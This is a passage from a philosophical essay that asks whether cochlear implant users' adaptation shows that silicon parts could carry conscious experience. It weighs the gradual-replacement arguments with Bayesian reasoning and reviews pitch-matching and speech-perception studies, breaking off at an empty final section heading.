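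The second half of the dilemma is weak. Two people's scans can both show activity in the visual cortex while their brains are in different states. The neurons there may be firing in different patterns, and the rest of the brain may be doing different things, as one would expect when one person is using a fingertip and the other their eyes. Maimon and Hemmo themselves point out that brain imaging tracks blood flow and measures neural activity only indirectly.

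The emphasis on existing mechanisms also proves less than it seems to, because the right hemisphere's language connections may have existed for decades and still be a different basis for language from the left's. Figdor (2010), in *Neuroscience and the Multiple Realization of Cognitive Functions*, argues that neuroscientists have their own concept for this, degeneracy, in which different structures can perform the same function. She doesn't count duplicates, such as a person's two kidneys. Maimon and Hemmo reply that her version of degeneracy is too weak to threaten the claim that mental states are identical to brain states, so part of the disagreement is over how different two structures have to be.

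On the facts about the brain, Maimon and Hemmo have the better of Block and Fodor. The early case for multiple realization appealed partly to equipotentiality, the idea that any region of the cortex could in principle take on any function, and Figdor notes that even researchers who think the brain works as a whole now reject it. Plasticity works within limits that existing wiring sets. (How far a lost function can really move after an injury is a matter for later.)

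Neither view, if correct, would settle much about silicon, however. If Block and Fodor were right, a mental state could move around the brain, but every place it moved to would consist of neurons. If Maimon and Hemmo are right, states of the same mental kind share a physical feature, but that feature could be very abstract, like temperature. Two gases can differ in the position and speed of every particle and still have the same temperature, because their average kinetic energy is the same. Maimon and Hemmo allow that two physical states could likewise share the relevant feature and be "wildly and radically different" in other respects. Nothing in the aphasia or Braille cases shows that only neurons could have this feature.

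### Is it the learning that matters?

In *The Radical Plasticity Thesis*, the psychologist Axel Cleeremans (2011) proposes that consciousness is something the brain learns to do. Most theories instead treat it as a property that some brain states have and others lack.

Cleeremans starts from the fact that much information processing happens without consciousness. Computers do it, and so do people with blindsight, who can respond to things in a part of the visual field where they report seeing nothing. So representing a red cup isn't enough to experience one. Cleeremans (2008) argues in *Consciousness* that how conscious a representation is depends on properties such as its strength and its stability over time, which it acquires through learning. The brain must also learn about its own states. It does this by continuously and unconsciously redescribing its activity to itself, building representations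 of its representations. In a later statement of the thesis, Cleeremans adds that a subject must have learned to care about some of its states more than others.

If Cleeremans is right, implant users' learning is more than practice at a hard listening task. A standard cochlear implant converts sound into pulses by a fixed procedure. Of the two, only the brain learns about its own states and cares about anything. His account therefore gives a good reason to place the experience in the brain rather than the implant.

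But that reason concerns learning rather than cells. Cleeremans writes mostly about brains and neural plasticity because he studies brains. When he states the requirement in general terms, he applies it to "cognitive systems", and *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, a review of the field, quotes him as limiting experience to "special physical entities, namely cognitive agents". Someone could add the claim that only living things can care about their own states, which would bring back something close to Bekkers and Ciaunica's view, but implant users' progress doesn't support that claim. Without it, an artificial part that learned about its own activity in the right way would be a candidate for supporting experience.

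The thesis also fits poorly with Dobkin's first day with the implant, when he heard his audiologist's voice as soon as she switched the device on. He had this experience before his brain had learned anything about the implant. Cleeremans could reply that Dobkin's brain had already done the necessary learning during decades of ordinary hearing. That seems right, but it means that the months of adaptation changed what Dobkin heard and did not make his hearing conscious.

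### Dividing the credit

The brain could explain the whole improvement without doing all the essential work, as a simplified example shows. The scores below are invented round numbers for the share of words that an otherwise completely deaf person recognises by ear.

| | Untrained brain | Trained brain |
|---|---|---|
| Device off | 0% | 0% |
| Device on | 20% | 65% |

The argument from difference relies on the bottom row. With the device on, training raises the score from 20% to 65%, so the brain's learning adds 45 points. In the top row, where the device is off, the same training adds nothing, because a trained brain with no input recognises no words. The device's effect also depends on training, since it adds 20 points for an untrained brain and 65 for a trained one.

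How the final 65 points divide between the device and the brain's learning depends on which we add first. If we add the device first, it gets 20 points and the learning gets 45. If we add the training first, the learning gets nothing and the device gets all 65. When two factors work only in combination, there is no fact about how much of the result belongs to each. Averaging the two results would give the device 42.5 points and the learning 22.5, but that is a bookkeeping rule, not a discovery about hearing.

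In real life the device always comes first and the learning follows, so it is natural to attribute the poor hearing of the first day to the device and everything after it to the brain. Marasco's participants did not improve gradually. Their performance went from one level to another at the flick of a switch, and an observer who saw only that might credit the device with everything.

Also, the table reports word scores, which don't measure where an experience takes place. The brain is essential to hearing because nobody can hear without one, but the implant is essential in the same sense for a deaf person listening to speech. The brain is very likely essential in a stronger sense too, because the activity that makes up the experience happens there. The evidence for this comes from dreams, phantom sensations and brain damage, and it would be just as strong if implants worked perfectly from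 the start, without the brain having to adapt.

Whether that activity has to occur in living cells is a further question. The table's columns differ in training, but both describe a living brain, so comparing them cannot show whether the learning had to happen in living tissue.

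## The case that adaptation leaves the question open

People who hold the third position think an implant user's progress provides almost no evidence about whether silicon can support conscious function, because the brain would have to learn the new signal either way.

### Two claims about artificial parts

The other two positions tend to treat two claims as one. The implant claim is that a particular device, such as Dobkin's, carries part of its user's experience. The possibility claim is that some artificial part could do so, perhaps one not yet built. If the implant claim is true of even one device, the possibility claim is also true. But the possibility claim could be true even if the implant claim is false of every device now in use, just as the failure of every powered aeroplane before 1903 didn't show that powered flight was impossible.

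Adaptation bears mainly on the implant claim, because it is evidence about how one device and one brain divide the work. Dobkin's brain probably fused the several voices he heard from each speaker, but that is no reason to think a more capable device, deeper in the hearing pathway, couldn't do the same.

Someone can readily accept that artificial systems can have minds and still reject the implant claim. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar defends a permissive kind of functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. According to Pelczar, anything that turns signals from the body into signals to the body exactly as your brain does has the same mental properties as you, whatever its internal wiring. But Pelczar draws the brain's boundary at the neurons that exchange signals directly with the body, and treats the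 body as the brain's environment. A cochlear implant stimulates a nerve outside that boundary, so on this view the implant is presumably part of the environment too.

The reverse is also possible. *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* (Saad, 2024) describes hybrid views, on which the physical basis of an experience is partly biological and partly not. If a hybrid view is right, an implant could help make up a person's hearing even though nothing without living tissue could hear. Saad's "biological requirement" is the thesis that, at least under the actual laws of nature, having an experience requires having some biological state. It is compatible with both the implant claim and the possibility claim. So even if Sunday Grève and Yu are right that a prosthetic limb partly constitutes its user's consciousness, Thesea might still lose hers when the surgeons remove the last of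 her living tissue.

### How far the odds move

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure how much a result should change someone's mind. It compares how strongly two hypotheses predicted the result:

posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the result under hypothesis A ÷ probability of the result under hypothesis B)

The parts view is that artificial parts could carry conscious function, and the tissue view is that only living tissue could. Suppose the probability that a new implant user perceives better after some months is 0.90 if the parts view is true and 0.85 if the tissue view is true. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

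Dividing 0.90 by 0.85 gives about 1.06. Someone who began with even odds on the parts view would end with odds of 1.06 to 1, which raises their confidence from 50% to 51.4%. Swapping the two numbers would lower it to 48.6%. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Simulation Scenarios*, puts the chance that computer simulations could have roughly humanlike experience at 10%. That isn't quite the parts view, but someone who gave the parts view the same 10% would still be doubtful afterward, at 10.5%.

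The two probabilities are close because supporters of both views know that implant users have living brains and that living brains learn. Someone who thinks silicon could be conscious still expects a man with 22 electrodes in his cochlea to need practice.

The small shifts don't keep adding up over many users, because the users' progress isn't independent evidence. Once we know that brains can learn to use these signals, the next user will probably improve too on either view, so the ratio is practically 1. If each user's progress did count as fresh evidence, about 40 users would bring even odds to ten to one, and the million people with cochlear implants would settle the question. By contrast, a single result with a probability of 0.90 on the parts view and 0.10 on the tissue view would move even odds to nine to one.

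The same arithmetic explains why a confound removes support for a claim without refuting it. Someone who has never heard of plasticity might think that users could hardly improve unless the implant was becoming part of their minds. She might give improvement a probability of 0.90 on the parts view and only 0.10 on the tissue view, and so take Dobkin's first year as strong evidence for artificial parts. If she then learns that brains adjust to many kinds of strange input, she raises the 0.10 to 0.85, which removes nearly all of the support for artificial parts.

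Her odds are now roughly where they were before she heard of Dobkin, not lower. Similarly, learning that the runner joined a club the week she bought her shoes is no evidence that the shoes are useless. We would need something else to show that, such as slower times whenever she wore them. People who conclude that silicon can't carry experience because the brain's learning explains the improvement are treating a lack of evidence that it can as evidence that it can't.

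### The mismatch argument

The mismatch argument is a reason to doubt that present implants can serve as early versions of the silicon neurons in Chalmers's gradual replacement argument. Chalmers assumes that each new part is functionally equivalent to the one it replaces, so the rest of the brain has nothing to learn. Users of present implants have to learn because the device's signals differ from those of the lost cells. Their progress therefore doesn't test what would happen with functionally equivalent parts.

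By this argument, the failures of implants don't count against gradual replacement any more than their successes support it. Dobkin no longer enjoys music, but this isn't evidence against Chalmers, who never claimed that 22 electrodes would work as well as a healthy cochlea.

In the thought experiment, the remaining neurons carry on just as before, so Chalmers can say that the person's reports won't change. An implant, by contrast, stays much the same while the neurons adapt to it, until the person can again do something like what they used to do. Thesea's nervous system would adapt in the same way, so we can't use Chalmers's argument to conclude that she would stay conscious.

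### What a replacement neuron would have to copy

Making an equivalent part may be much harder than the thought experiment suggests. The philosopher Rosa Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that evolution has tangled the brain's signalling with its metabolism, and that much of what neurons do for one another goes beyond all-or-nothing electrical pulses. Pober and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, list some of the details. The speed of a signal depends on the length of the neuron's branches. The cell's membrane has tens of thousands of channels that respond to different chemicals. Nitric oxide passes through membranes and acts on structures inside the cell. Blood flow and the supporting glial cells also affect the neuron's behaviour. They think a replacement that matched all of this would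 probably have to be another biological neuron.

A neuron also changes itself. Cao suggests counting these internal changes among its outputs, because they alter how it will respond to later inputs. Suppose a neuron fires only when three signals reach it at once, and a chip copies this rule exactly. After a week of practice, the neuron would have fired on two signals, but the chip would still need three. A fixed chip therefore matches a neuron only briefly. Engineers could give the chip a rule for changing itself, but it would have to be the same rule the neuron follows, with the same sensitivity to whatever chemical conditions trigger the change. Implants usually succeed with the help of changes in the rest of the brain, but an implant that replaces a neuron must also change as the neuron would.

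Someone might object that the capacity to change doesn't matter for what a person perceives at a given instant. Cao grants that we may be able to ignore it when copying a few hundred milliseconds of brain activity, though she suspects that even over shorter periods self-modification may help keep the system stable. A few hundred milliseconds might be long enough for a brief tone, but a patient has to live with the chip for years.

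Godfrey-Smith (2023) argues in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate doesn't really make sense, because functional similarity is a matter of degree. If some process takes a millisecond longer in the chip, the chip does something slightly different, and there is no correct answer to whether it counts as "the same thing". These differences accumulate as surgeons replace more neurons, and he sees no reason to assume that experience would stay the same.

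Chalmers has replied that "a close approximation is as good as the real thing". Neurons are noisy, so a neuron's response on any occasion could fall anywhere within a certain range, and a chip whose response falls within that range does as well as the neuron reliably can. Godfrey-Smith answers that this compares only single operations, whereas neurons keep changing as a result of their own activity, and the effects compound over time. This answer works well against a fixed chip, which would stop matching the neuron as the neuron's range of responses moved, but less well against a chip that changes by the same rules. Two exact copies of a living brain would also come to differ because of noise, and nobody would conclude that one of them was losing consciousness.

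Cao doubts that anything very unlike a brain could have the same functional organisation as one, but she doesn't dispute Chalmers's principle that the same organisation would bring the same experience. Pelczar contrasts her position with Ned Block's view that biology contributes something to consciousness beyond its function. Cao's doubts concern the whole range of a creature's mental life. She is agnostic or even optimistic about narrow capacities under restricted conditions, where far fewer details matter. Turning sound into signals for the auditory nerve looks like a narrow capacity, so her argument leaves room for much better cochlear implants. But even an implant that did a hair cell's job perfectly would be little evidence about whether the cortex could be replaced.

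### Whether a rougher match would be enough

Functionalists can reply that a part only has to match a neuron in the respects that matter for consciousness. For example, coffee changes the chemistry of the whole brain, but people who drink it still see red cups as red. Cao quotes the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who compares the patterns that matter in a living brain to the spiral of a tornado, which keeps its shape while everything in it swirls. If other materials could produce such patterns, a replacement could get many small details wrong and still match the neuron in the respects that matter. Cao is less confident than Chirimuuta that such patterns exist.

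Pelczar requires a match only in the brain's inputs and outputs, and illustrates this with a version of Block's Blockhead thought experiment. Surgeons remove a person's brain and link the body by radio to a computer holding an enormous set of spreadsheets. The computer looks up each pattern of signals from the senses, sends the muscles the response listed beside it, and opens the next sheet. The spreadsheets are so complete that the body behaves exactly as it would have with its own brain. On Pelczar's view, this system has a mind. Most functionalists would deny or at least doubt this, because they think the internal wiring matters too. So functionalists disagree about how close the match has to be, and whether a given part counts as equivalent depends on who is right.

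*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) asks defenders of living tissue to say what the tissue does that matters for consciousness. If the answer is a continuous flow of energy, for instance, engineers can add that to the list of things a replacement must reproduce. The request is fair, but functionalists also need a reason for leaving the other details off the list.

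Nervous tissue passes signals from cell to cell and also produces slower electrical rhythms across large areas, and Godfrey-Smith thinks this combination is central to experience. Part of his evidence comes from an experiment in which Grabowska and colleagues showed fruit flies two objects that flickered at different rates. Activity in the flies' brains normally matched the flicker of the larger object. When the experimenters made the smaller object more attractive by using light to activate a reward circuit, the flies were more likely to attend to it, and a faster rhythm in their brains synchronized with its flicker.

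This links the rhythms to attention, which isn't the same as experience. But research of this kind could bear on the possibility claim, since it concerns what nervous tissue does that a chip might or might not do. Even Godfrey-Smith, who thinks present computers have the wrong hardware, allows that an artificial system with similar physical activity might be conscious without being alive.

### What if the parts were perfect?

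Mogensen argues that even if engineers made parts that matched neurons in every functional respect, Chalmers wouldn't have shown that the resulting silicon brain was conscious. Chalmers considers whether experience could disappear suddenly or fade as these parts replaced neurons. Mogensen describes a third way it could disappear, which depends on vagueness.

He compares the brain to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace it with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some stage it is unclear whether there is still a bronze statue on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze statue of anyone else. Suppose that a vivid experience of a basketball game just is a certain pattern of brain activity. As silicon replaces the neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity. While this is unclear, there is no fact about whether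 the person is having the vivid experience, but they are definitely not having a dimmer one. So nobody ever has a faded experience and sincerely describes it as vivid, the outcome Chalmers found so implausible.

The order of the replacements causes a problem for this answer. Imagine that surgeons first replace all the neurons that encode visual information, and no others. Someone who thinks consciousness needs living tissue may seem committed to saying that the patient goes blind, keeps their other senses, and doesn't notice the blindness. Some people with brain damage deny that they are blind, a condition called Anton syndrome, but this patient would have no such malfunction.

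Mogensen replies with holism, the idea that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to the whole. If so, activity in the hearing areas is conscious only as part of a pattern that spans the brain. That pattern now runs partly through silicon, so the doubt applies to the entire experience, and the patient doesn't lose sight while keeping hearing. Ordinary damage to the visual cortex differs because it leaves an entirely biological pattern that lacks visual information.

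A patient with a perfect visual-cortex prosthesis would describe everything normally from the first day, without any learning, but on Mogensen's account it would still be unclear whether they were conscious. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to settle the question with something like Susan Schneider's Chip Test, in which a person reports whether their experience survives such a replacement.

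The reply requires that someone chatting about a basketball game be neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious. Chalmers accepts holism but thinks consciousness has no borderline cases. Mogensen responds that "brain activity" obviously has borderline cases, so insisting that consciousness has none comes close to assuming that it isn't brain activity. Other philosophers reject holism because they think local activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. But people may be unable to report an experience produced this way, which casts doubt on Chalmers's assumption that they are generally right about what they experience.

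Supporters of integrated information theory resist Chalmers for a different reason. They tie consciousness to a system's physical cause-and-effect structure, and *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) notes that they have constructed simple systems that are functionally equivalent but, according to the theory, differ in experience. Mogensen claims only that Chalmers's argument doesn't establish that a silicon brain would be conscious, and neither objection shows that it wouldn't be.

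### Where the burden of proof lies

Pober and Schwitzgebel agree with Cao and Godfrey-Smith that nobody could swap neurons for chips and preserve every relevant function, but they think consciousness can arise in very different materials. In their view, the failure of gradual replacement shows at most that *humanlike* consciousness may need something very like a human brain. It leaves open whether other kinds of consciousness need one.

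Their own argument assumes that, over the lifetime of the observable universe, at least a thousand alien species reach roughly human levels of communication, cooperation and goal-seeking. That is one species for every billion galaxies, far below the median estimate in a survey of scientists. Life on other worlds could use different amino acids, or a solvent such as sulphuric acid instead of water, so these species probably don't all share our chemistry. They argue that it would be suspiciously lucky if only creatures made of our materials were conscious. They call this a Copernican principle, after the astronomer who removed the Earth from the centre of the universe, and they treat it as a default that evidence could overturn.

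Even if Pober and Schwitzgebel are right, their argument concerns whole organisms that evolved with their own chemistry. An implant has to take part in a human experience, and they grant that humanlike consciousness may tolerate little change of material. Someone could therefore accept that all thousand alien minds are conscious and still doubt that silicon could carry any part of Dobkin's experience of hearing.

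The two authors disagree about computer chips. Pober thinks we should assume that a material can't support consciousness until we have a reason to think it can, and that the argument from aliens provides no such reason for present chips. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we accept that consciousness doesn't require our own substrate, anyone who rules out silicon has to show either that chips can't support sufficiently sophisticated behaviour or that silicon is worse than carbon in some other way.

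In Bayesian terms, Pober and Schwitzgebel disagree about the prior odds that silicon can be conscious. Implant users' progress multiplies anyone's odds by a number close to one, so it gives Pober little reason to become more open to the possibility and Schwitzgebel little reason to become less open.

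## Do the percepts change, or the way users interpret them?

Implant users who say they hear better after a year could mean several things. The sensation itself may have changed, so that a voice that used to sound like a chipmunk's now sounds like a man's. They may have got better at telling one sensation from another (discrimination). Or they may have got better at using the same sensations to understand speech.

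Learning Morse code shows how interpretation can change without a matching change in the percepts. A beginner hears a blur of beeps. With practice they can tell short beeps from long ones at speed, and later they hear letters and whole words, but the pitch of the beeps stays the same.

Whether the percepts themselves change matters most to people who think adaptation undercuts the artificial-parts claim, because their argument depends on the percepts improving. If users mostly get better at working out what people are saying, their progress is evidence more about language skills than about what makes up the experience of a sound.

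A percept isn't entirely separate from how a person interprets it. We seem to hear gaps between the words of our own language, though the sound often has none, so understanding may change the percept as well. Pitch is a simpler case, and researchers have measured it in cochlear implant users over several years.

### The coffee tasters and the hearing ear

In his 1988 essay *Quining Qualia*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the basic difficulty with two imaginary coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, who have worked for Maxwell House for six years and no longer enjoy the coffee. Chase says it tastes the same as ever but he has become harder to please. Sanborn says his standards are the same but the coffee tastes different to him now. Dennett argues that neither man can tell by introspection whether he is right, because each has to compare today's taste with a memory that may also have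 changed.

An implant user who says after three years that voices sound normal is in the same position. Either voices have come to sound different to her, or her idea of normal has changed. Dobkin, too, had only old memories of natural voices to compare them with.

People who are deaf in one ear can listen to a sound through the implant and then immediately through their healthy ear. A researcher can alter the sound in the healthy ear until the two match, write down the settings, and repeat the test years later. The healthy ear gives these users a stable reference, whereas Sanborn could only compare the coffee with his memory of how it used to taste.

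### Does the implant's pitch become more natural?

The nerve cells beside each electrode normally signal a particular frequency. The frequency-to-place mismatch is the difference between that frequency and the one the implant assigns to the electrode. It tends to be large with short electrode arrays, because their deepest electrode sits well before the part of the cochlea that handles low pitches. If perceived pitch depended only on place, a deep voice would sound high.

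In *Upward Shifts in the Internal Representation of Frequency Can Persist* (2022), Dorman, Natale and colleagues tested five women with one normal ear and a short electrode array in the other. The implants sent sounds to nerve cells that normally signal frequencies one to two octaves higher. An octave is a doubling of frequency, so a 300 Hz sound would reach cells that normally signal 600 to 1,200 Hz.

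The researchers played a sentence in a man's voice, such as "Do you like camping?", first to the implant and then to the normal ear. Each woman said how the second version would have to change to sound like the first. The researchers then raised the second version's pitch, flattened its intonation, blurred it or made it metallic until she said it was very close to the first. They did this about 8 months after activation on average, and again at about 35 months.

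If the women's brains had been correcting the shift, the second match should have needed less alteration. Four of the women had needed a higher-pitched voice the first time, by 80, 10, 10 and 30 Hz, and they needed the same increases more than two years later. Four of the five also needed higher formants (the resonances of the vocal tract) at the second test, which make a speaker sound smaller. The fifth had needed raised formants at first but no longer did. One woman went from no shift at all to a very large one, but she rated her two matches only 7 and 8 out of 10, so her results are the least reliable.

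The women's descriptions changed much more than their matches. Four of the five remembered the implant sounding like a chipmunk at first, and by the second test four called it "normal". One of them described it as clear, crisp, full, lush and rich. Yet the sound she rated 9.8 out of 10 as a match had a voice 80 Hz too high, a quarter of the natural intonation, heavy blurring and a metallic ring. Dorman and colleagues suggest that "normal" may have come to mean familiar, and warn researchers to be wary of such reports. She seems more like Chase than Sanborn, because her standard changed while the sound stayed much the same.

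Other users have experienced large shifts in pitch. Reiss and colleagues studied people with hybrid implants, which combine a short electrode array with the user's remaining natural hearing. They compared the pitch from an electrode with tones in the other ear, at stages from the first day to five years. In 2007 they reported that the pitch often shifted during the first few years, sometimes by as much as two octaves. They later found shifts of up to three octaves, in directions that reduced the mismatch between the pitch users heard and the frequencies assigned to the electrodes. When those frequencies changed, the pitch tended to follow, sometimes reversing direction.

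The reversals are the most convincing evidence. The death of nerve fibres near an electrode might make the pitch drift, but there is no reason it would make the pitch change in step with the software. These users' brains seem to have been retuning the sensation to match the electrode's new settings.

It isn't clear why the women in the Dorman study didn't show the same drift. Dorman and colleagues suggest that plasticity may be limited when the mismatch is large, but the hybrid users overcame mismatches at least as large. The women may have already adapted by their first test, 3 to 20 months after activation. Or the brain may have little need to correct one ear when the other works well. Other studies have also failed to find a consistent drift, so whether it occurs probably depends on the person.

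In *The sound sensation of a pure tone in cochlear implant recipients*, Marozeau, Gnansia and colleagues (2020) tested ten implant users with normal or nearly normal hearing in the other ear. Six were tested at both 3 and 12 months, one only at 3 months and three only at 12. The participants heard a pure tone through the implant and moved a pen on a tablet to adjust a tone in the other ear until it matched. On average, they matched a 250 Hz tone to one of 506 Hz, and a 1,050 Hz tone to one of 901 Hz. These matches didn't change significantly between sessions.

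The participants also built more complicated sounds, because an implant often turns a pure tone into something richer. The base frequency of these sounds fell from 552 Hz at 3 months to 264 Hz at 12 months, but it is a poor guide to the pitch anyone heard, because the sounds' components were mostly not spaced like those of a musical note. Base frequency was also the only one of five measured properties that changed significantly. With five independent tests at the usual threshold, there is about a 23% chance of getting at least one such result by luck.

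Pitch-matching results depend on how the test is run. According to *Considerations for Fitting Cochlear Implants Bimodally and to the Single-Sided Deaf*, a 2022 review, the range of frequencies offered can shift a match by more than two thirds of an octave, and the starting frequency can also affect it. *Pitch Matching in Cochlear Implant Users With Single-Sided Deafness* adds that the type of comparison sound can influence the match. These biases could hide a small drift in pitch or make one appear, but they are less likely to explain a drift of two or three octaves that follows the device's settings.

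### Changing the device instead of waiting for the brain

In *Matching the pitch perception of the cochlear implanted ear*, Tóth, Németh and colleagues (2023) worked with twelve people who were deaf in one ear and still disliked the sound of their implants after one to five years of use. The participants compared five of the implant's 22 channels with tones in the healthy ear. The researchers then reprogrammed the processor so that each electrode received frequencies close to the pitch it produced.

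Nearly all the participants said immediately that the implant sounded more natural. One woman had understood speech well soon after her operation but still had not got used to the implant's tone after two years. She now found it much more acceptable. Some people stopped hearing two different voices when one person spoke, a problem much like the one that took Dobkin's brain about five months to resolve. Two weeks later, average word recognition in noise had risen from 61% to 71%.

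The study had no control group, and the participants knew that someone had just retuned their implants to suit them, so expectation probably accounts for some of the benefit. Tóth and colleagues also chose people who were unhappy with their implants and had presumably adapted less than most. Even so, these people could still hear a mismatch after years of daily use, and new settings changed the sound before their brains had time to learn anything.

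### Telling sensations apart

Someone can get better at telling two sounds apart even if neither sounds natural. *Effect of Chronic Stimulation and Stimulus Level on Temporal Processing* (Carlyon, Guérit and colleagues, 2018) tested this in nine adults on the day their implants were activated and again two months later, and in seven of them at six months. The researchers bypassed the usual processor and sent trains of electrical pulses to a single electrode. Faster pulses sound higher, up to a limit.

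One task measured how different two pulse rates had to be for a user to tell which was higher. Excluding one person who found the task very hard, the necessary ratio fell from 1.23 to 1.16 in the first two months. For rates around 120 pulses per second, this means the necessary gap shrank from roughly 25 pulses per second to 18. The other task measured the rate above which faster pulses stopped sounding any higher, and this limit rose from 357 to 485 pulses per second. Neither measure changed significantly between two and six months.

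Practice at the test doesn't explain the improvement in the upper limit very well. The users did that task twice in each session without feedback, and they improved between sessions but not within them. Their everyday processors also sent pulses at a constant rate, so the users weren't practising with this cue at home.

A more serious problem is that the later tests used a stronger current. Carlyon and colleagues set every test at the most comfortable loudness, which required a current 1.7 decibels higher after two months. In a separate group of experienced users, stronger stimulation alone generally improved performance.

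The researchers therefore retested six of the original users at nine months with about the same current as on the first day, which now sounded softer. Four were significantly better at comparing slow pulse rates and one was worse. For the upper limit, one had improved, one had got worse and four showed no clear change. This extra test only partly removes the confound.

Other evidence also suggests that discrimination can improve. In *Perceptual learning of pitch provided by cochlear implant stimulation rate*, Bissmeyer, Hossain and Goldsworthy (2020) tested seven users once a week for three weeks, with two hours of training in each of the last two sessions. Most had had their implants for years. They got better at comparing the lower pulse rates, but the study had no untrained group, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from getting used to the test.

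In cats, researchers can measure the pulse-rate limit directly by recording from neurons in the inferior colliculus, a hearing relay below the cortex. *Cochlear Implant Research and Development in the Twenty-first Century*, a 2021 review, describes work in which cats deaf since birth received regular stimulation as adults, and their neurons became able to keep time with faster pulses. The timing of the signal itself improved, so the change can't be a matter of the cats learning what a sound means.

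### Understanding speech

Because people can guess words from context, they may understand more speech even when it doesn't sound any clearer. *Longitudinal Correlation of Frequency-to-Place Mismatch and Postoperative Speech Perception Outcomes* compares speech tests that allow different amounts of guessing, in 35 Japanese adults with the same model of electrode array. The researchers used CT scans to estimate each person's mismatch and tested speech recognition three times in the first year.

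The table gives the correlation between mismatch and test score, adjusted for age and for hearing before the operation. Zero means no relationship, and the closer the value is to −1, the more consistently people with more mismatch scored lower.

| Test | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consonants | −0.52 | −0.41 | −0.50 |
| Single syllables | −0.41 | −0.41 | −0.40 |
| Words | −0.39 | −0.39 | −0.20 |
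| Sentences | −0.35 | −0.28 | −0.13 |

In the consonant test, the vowel is always the same and there is no context to help, whereas listeners can use a sentence's grammar and meaning to fill in what they missed. By the end of the year, mismatch is only weakly related to word and sentence scores, but its relationship with consonant scores is almost as strong as at the start. We would expect this if users went on hearing shifted sounds and got better at compensating for them.

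But the pattern is only suggestive. Only the result for consonants at 3 months remained significant after the researchers corrected for twelve comparisons. By 12 months they had data for just 27 people, and 63% of patients scored above 80% on sentences, which left little room to detect an effect of mismatch. People with less mismatch also tended to have more deeply inserted electrodes, which could have helped them for other reasons.

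The trial by Lambriks and colleagues is another reason to doubt that mismatch is the main obstacle to understanding speech. New users alternated between two processors, one with standard settings and one that sent frequencies as nearly as possible to their natural places in the cochlea. The matched settings should have left the brain with less to learn, but over three months the standard settings did better on average on every outcome measured, and only two of the fourteen users preferred the matched ones. Lambriks and colleagues couldn't match the frequencies completely, because with many arrays that would mean discarding low frequencies that people need for speech.

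The women in the Dorman study also understood speech well despite the shift. At the first test they averaged 73% on sentences in quiet, compared with 63% in a large sample of implant users. By the second test their average had fallen to 63%, and four of the five scored lower than before. Over those two years their opinion of the sound generally improved, although their matches and comprehension did not.

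### Where the learning happens

Animal experiments can vary the brain while keeping the implant the same. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Erin Glennon and colleagues reported doing this in rats by stimulating the locus coeruleus, a small brainstem region that promotes plasticity elsewhere in the brain.

According to NYU Langone Health, where the team works, the researchers trained rats with normal hearing to press a button after one sound and to ignore others. They then deafened the rats, which could no longer do the task, gave them cochlear implants, and trained them again. Rats that also received stimulation of the locus coeruleus could do the task within three days, while the others took up to 16 days. According to Nature Asia, the researchers fitted 16 deaf rats with implants, and the animals' responses varied, as people's do.

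The researchers also recorded the natural activity of the locus coeruleus during training. At first, it was most active when a rat got food for a correct press. Later, it was most active when the sound played, and the rats in which this shift happened sooner also learned sooner.

The faster learning must have come from the brain, because the extra stimulation went there and not to the implant. It is less clear what the rats heard. The shift from food to sound suggests that they were learning what the sound meant, and so getting better at using it. They may also have become better at telling the sounds apart, but we can't tell from button presses whether the sounds became more natural. Mario Svirsky, one of the senior researchers, points out that the task used simple sounds, whereas people have to follow speech in noisy places.

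*Distinct cortical encoding of acoustic and electrical cochlear stimulation* (Hight, Insanally and colleagues, 2025) summarises the same laboratory's earlier recordings from single neurons in the auditory cortex. Before training, the neurons responded erratically to the implant, and the inhibition they received didn't match the excitation. After training, the two matched across the implant's electrodes, which might help a rat tell one electrode from another.

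Their own experiment compared natural and electrical hearing in the same animals. They placed a grid of 60 electrodes over the auditory cortex of rats and trained a computer program to identify tones from the brain activity the tones produced. In four rats, they then replaced natural hearing with an implant and tested the program on the activity the implant produced. The program was almost useless, transferring about 2% of the possible information on one measure and 0.2% on another. A program trained on the new activity could identify which of the implant's electrodes was active, so the activity did carry the information, in a different form.

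Hight and colleagues suggest that natural and electrical pitch may differ in kind, not just in clarity. I doubt the experiment shows this. The rats were under anaesthesia, and a program's failure to read a pattern is weak evidence about how the pattern would be experienced. Dobkin's brain had also learned from natural sound, yet he heard his audiologist's first words as a voice, though a robotic one.

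Some changes occur before signals reach the cortex. Carlyon and colleagues cite measurements in children, whose auditory nerve and brainstem responded slightly sooner after a year with an implant. The change at the nerve was less than 50 millionths of a second. This is far smaller than the timing differences the adult users could detect, so it probably doesn't explain much of their improvement.

### How far the hearing ear settles the matter

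Implant users with one healthy ear can compare sounds heard seconds apart, which avoids the part of Dennett's problem that comes from relying on old memories. When a woman says her implant sounds normal but matches it to a squeaky, metallic voice played to her healthy ear, we have good reason to think her standard has changed. A two-octave shift in the match itself is good reason to think the sensation has changed.

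But the same brain processes sound from both ears, so if months of implant use changed how everything sounded, the two ears could change together and the match between them would stay the same. Similarly, a table would still measure two metres if it and the ruler shrank by the same proportion. *Auditory cortical plasticity after cochlear implantation in asymmetric hearing loss*, a 2022 brain-imaging study, found that people who had used an implant for longer had somewhat more activity in the cortex opposite the implant when they listened with the other ear, but found no such relationship when they listened with the implant alone. This is a correlation across different people, and more activity need not mean a different sound, but it is a reason not to treat the healthy ear as an unchanging standard.

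A match also only shows that two sounds seem alike to the listener. Dennett would say that once we know how a listener compares, describes and reacts to the sounds, there is no further private fact about how the implant "really" sounds to her. People who disagree with him can still use the matches, as long as they remember that the matches are judgements too.

Implant users with one healthy ear may not be typical, either. They can follow most conversations without the implant, whereas someone deaf in both ears has to rely on it. Dobkin, who has a hearing aid in his other ear, is somewhere in between. The sound may therefore change more for most users than it did for the women with the lasting shift.

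### What the results mean for the three positions

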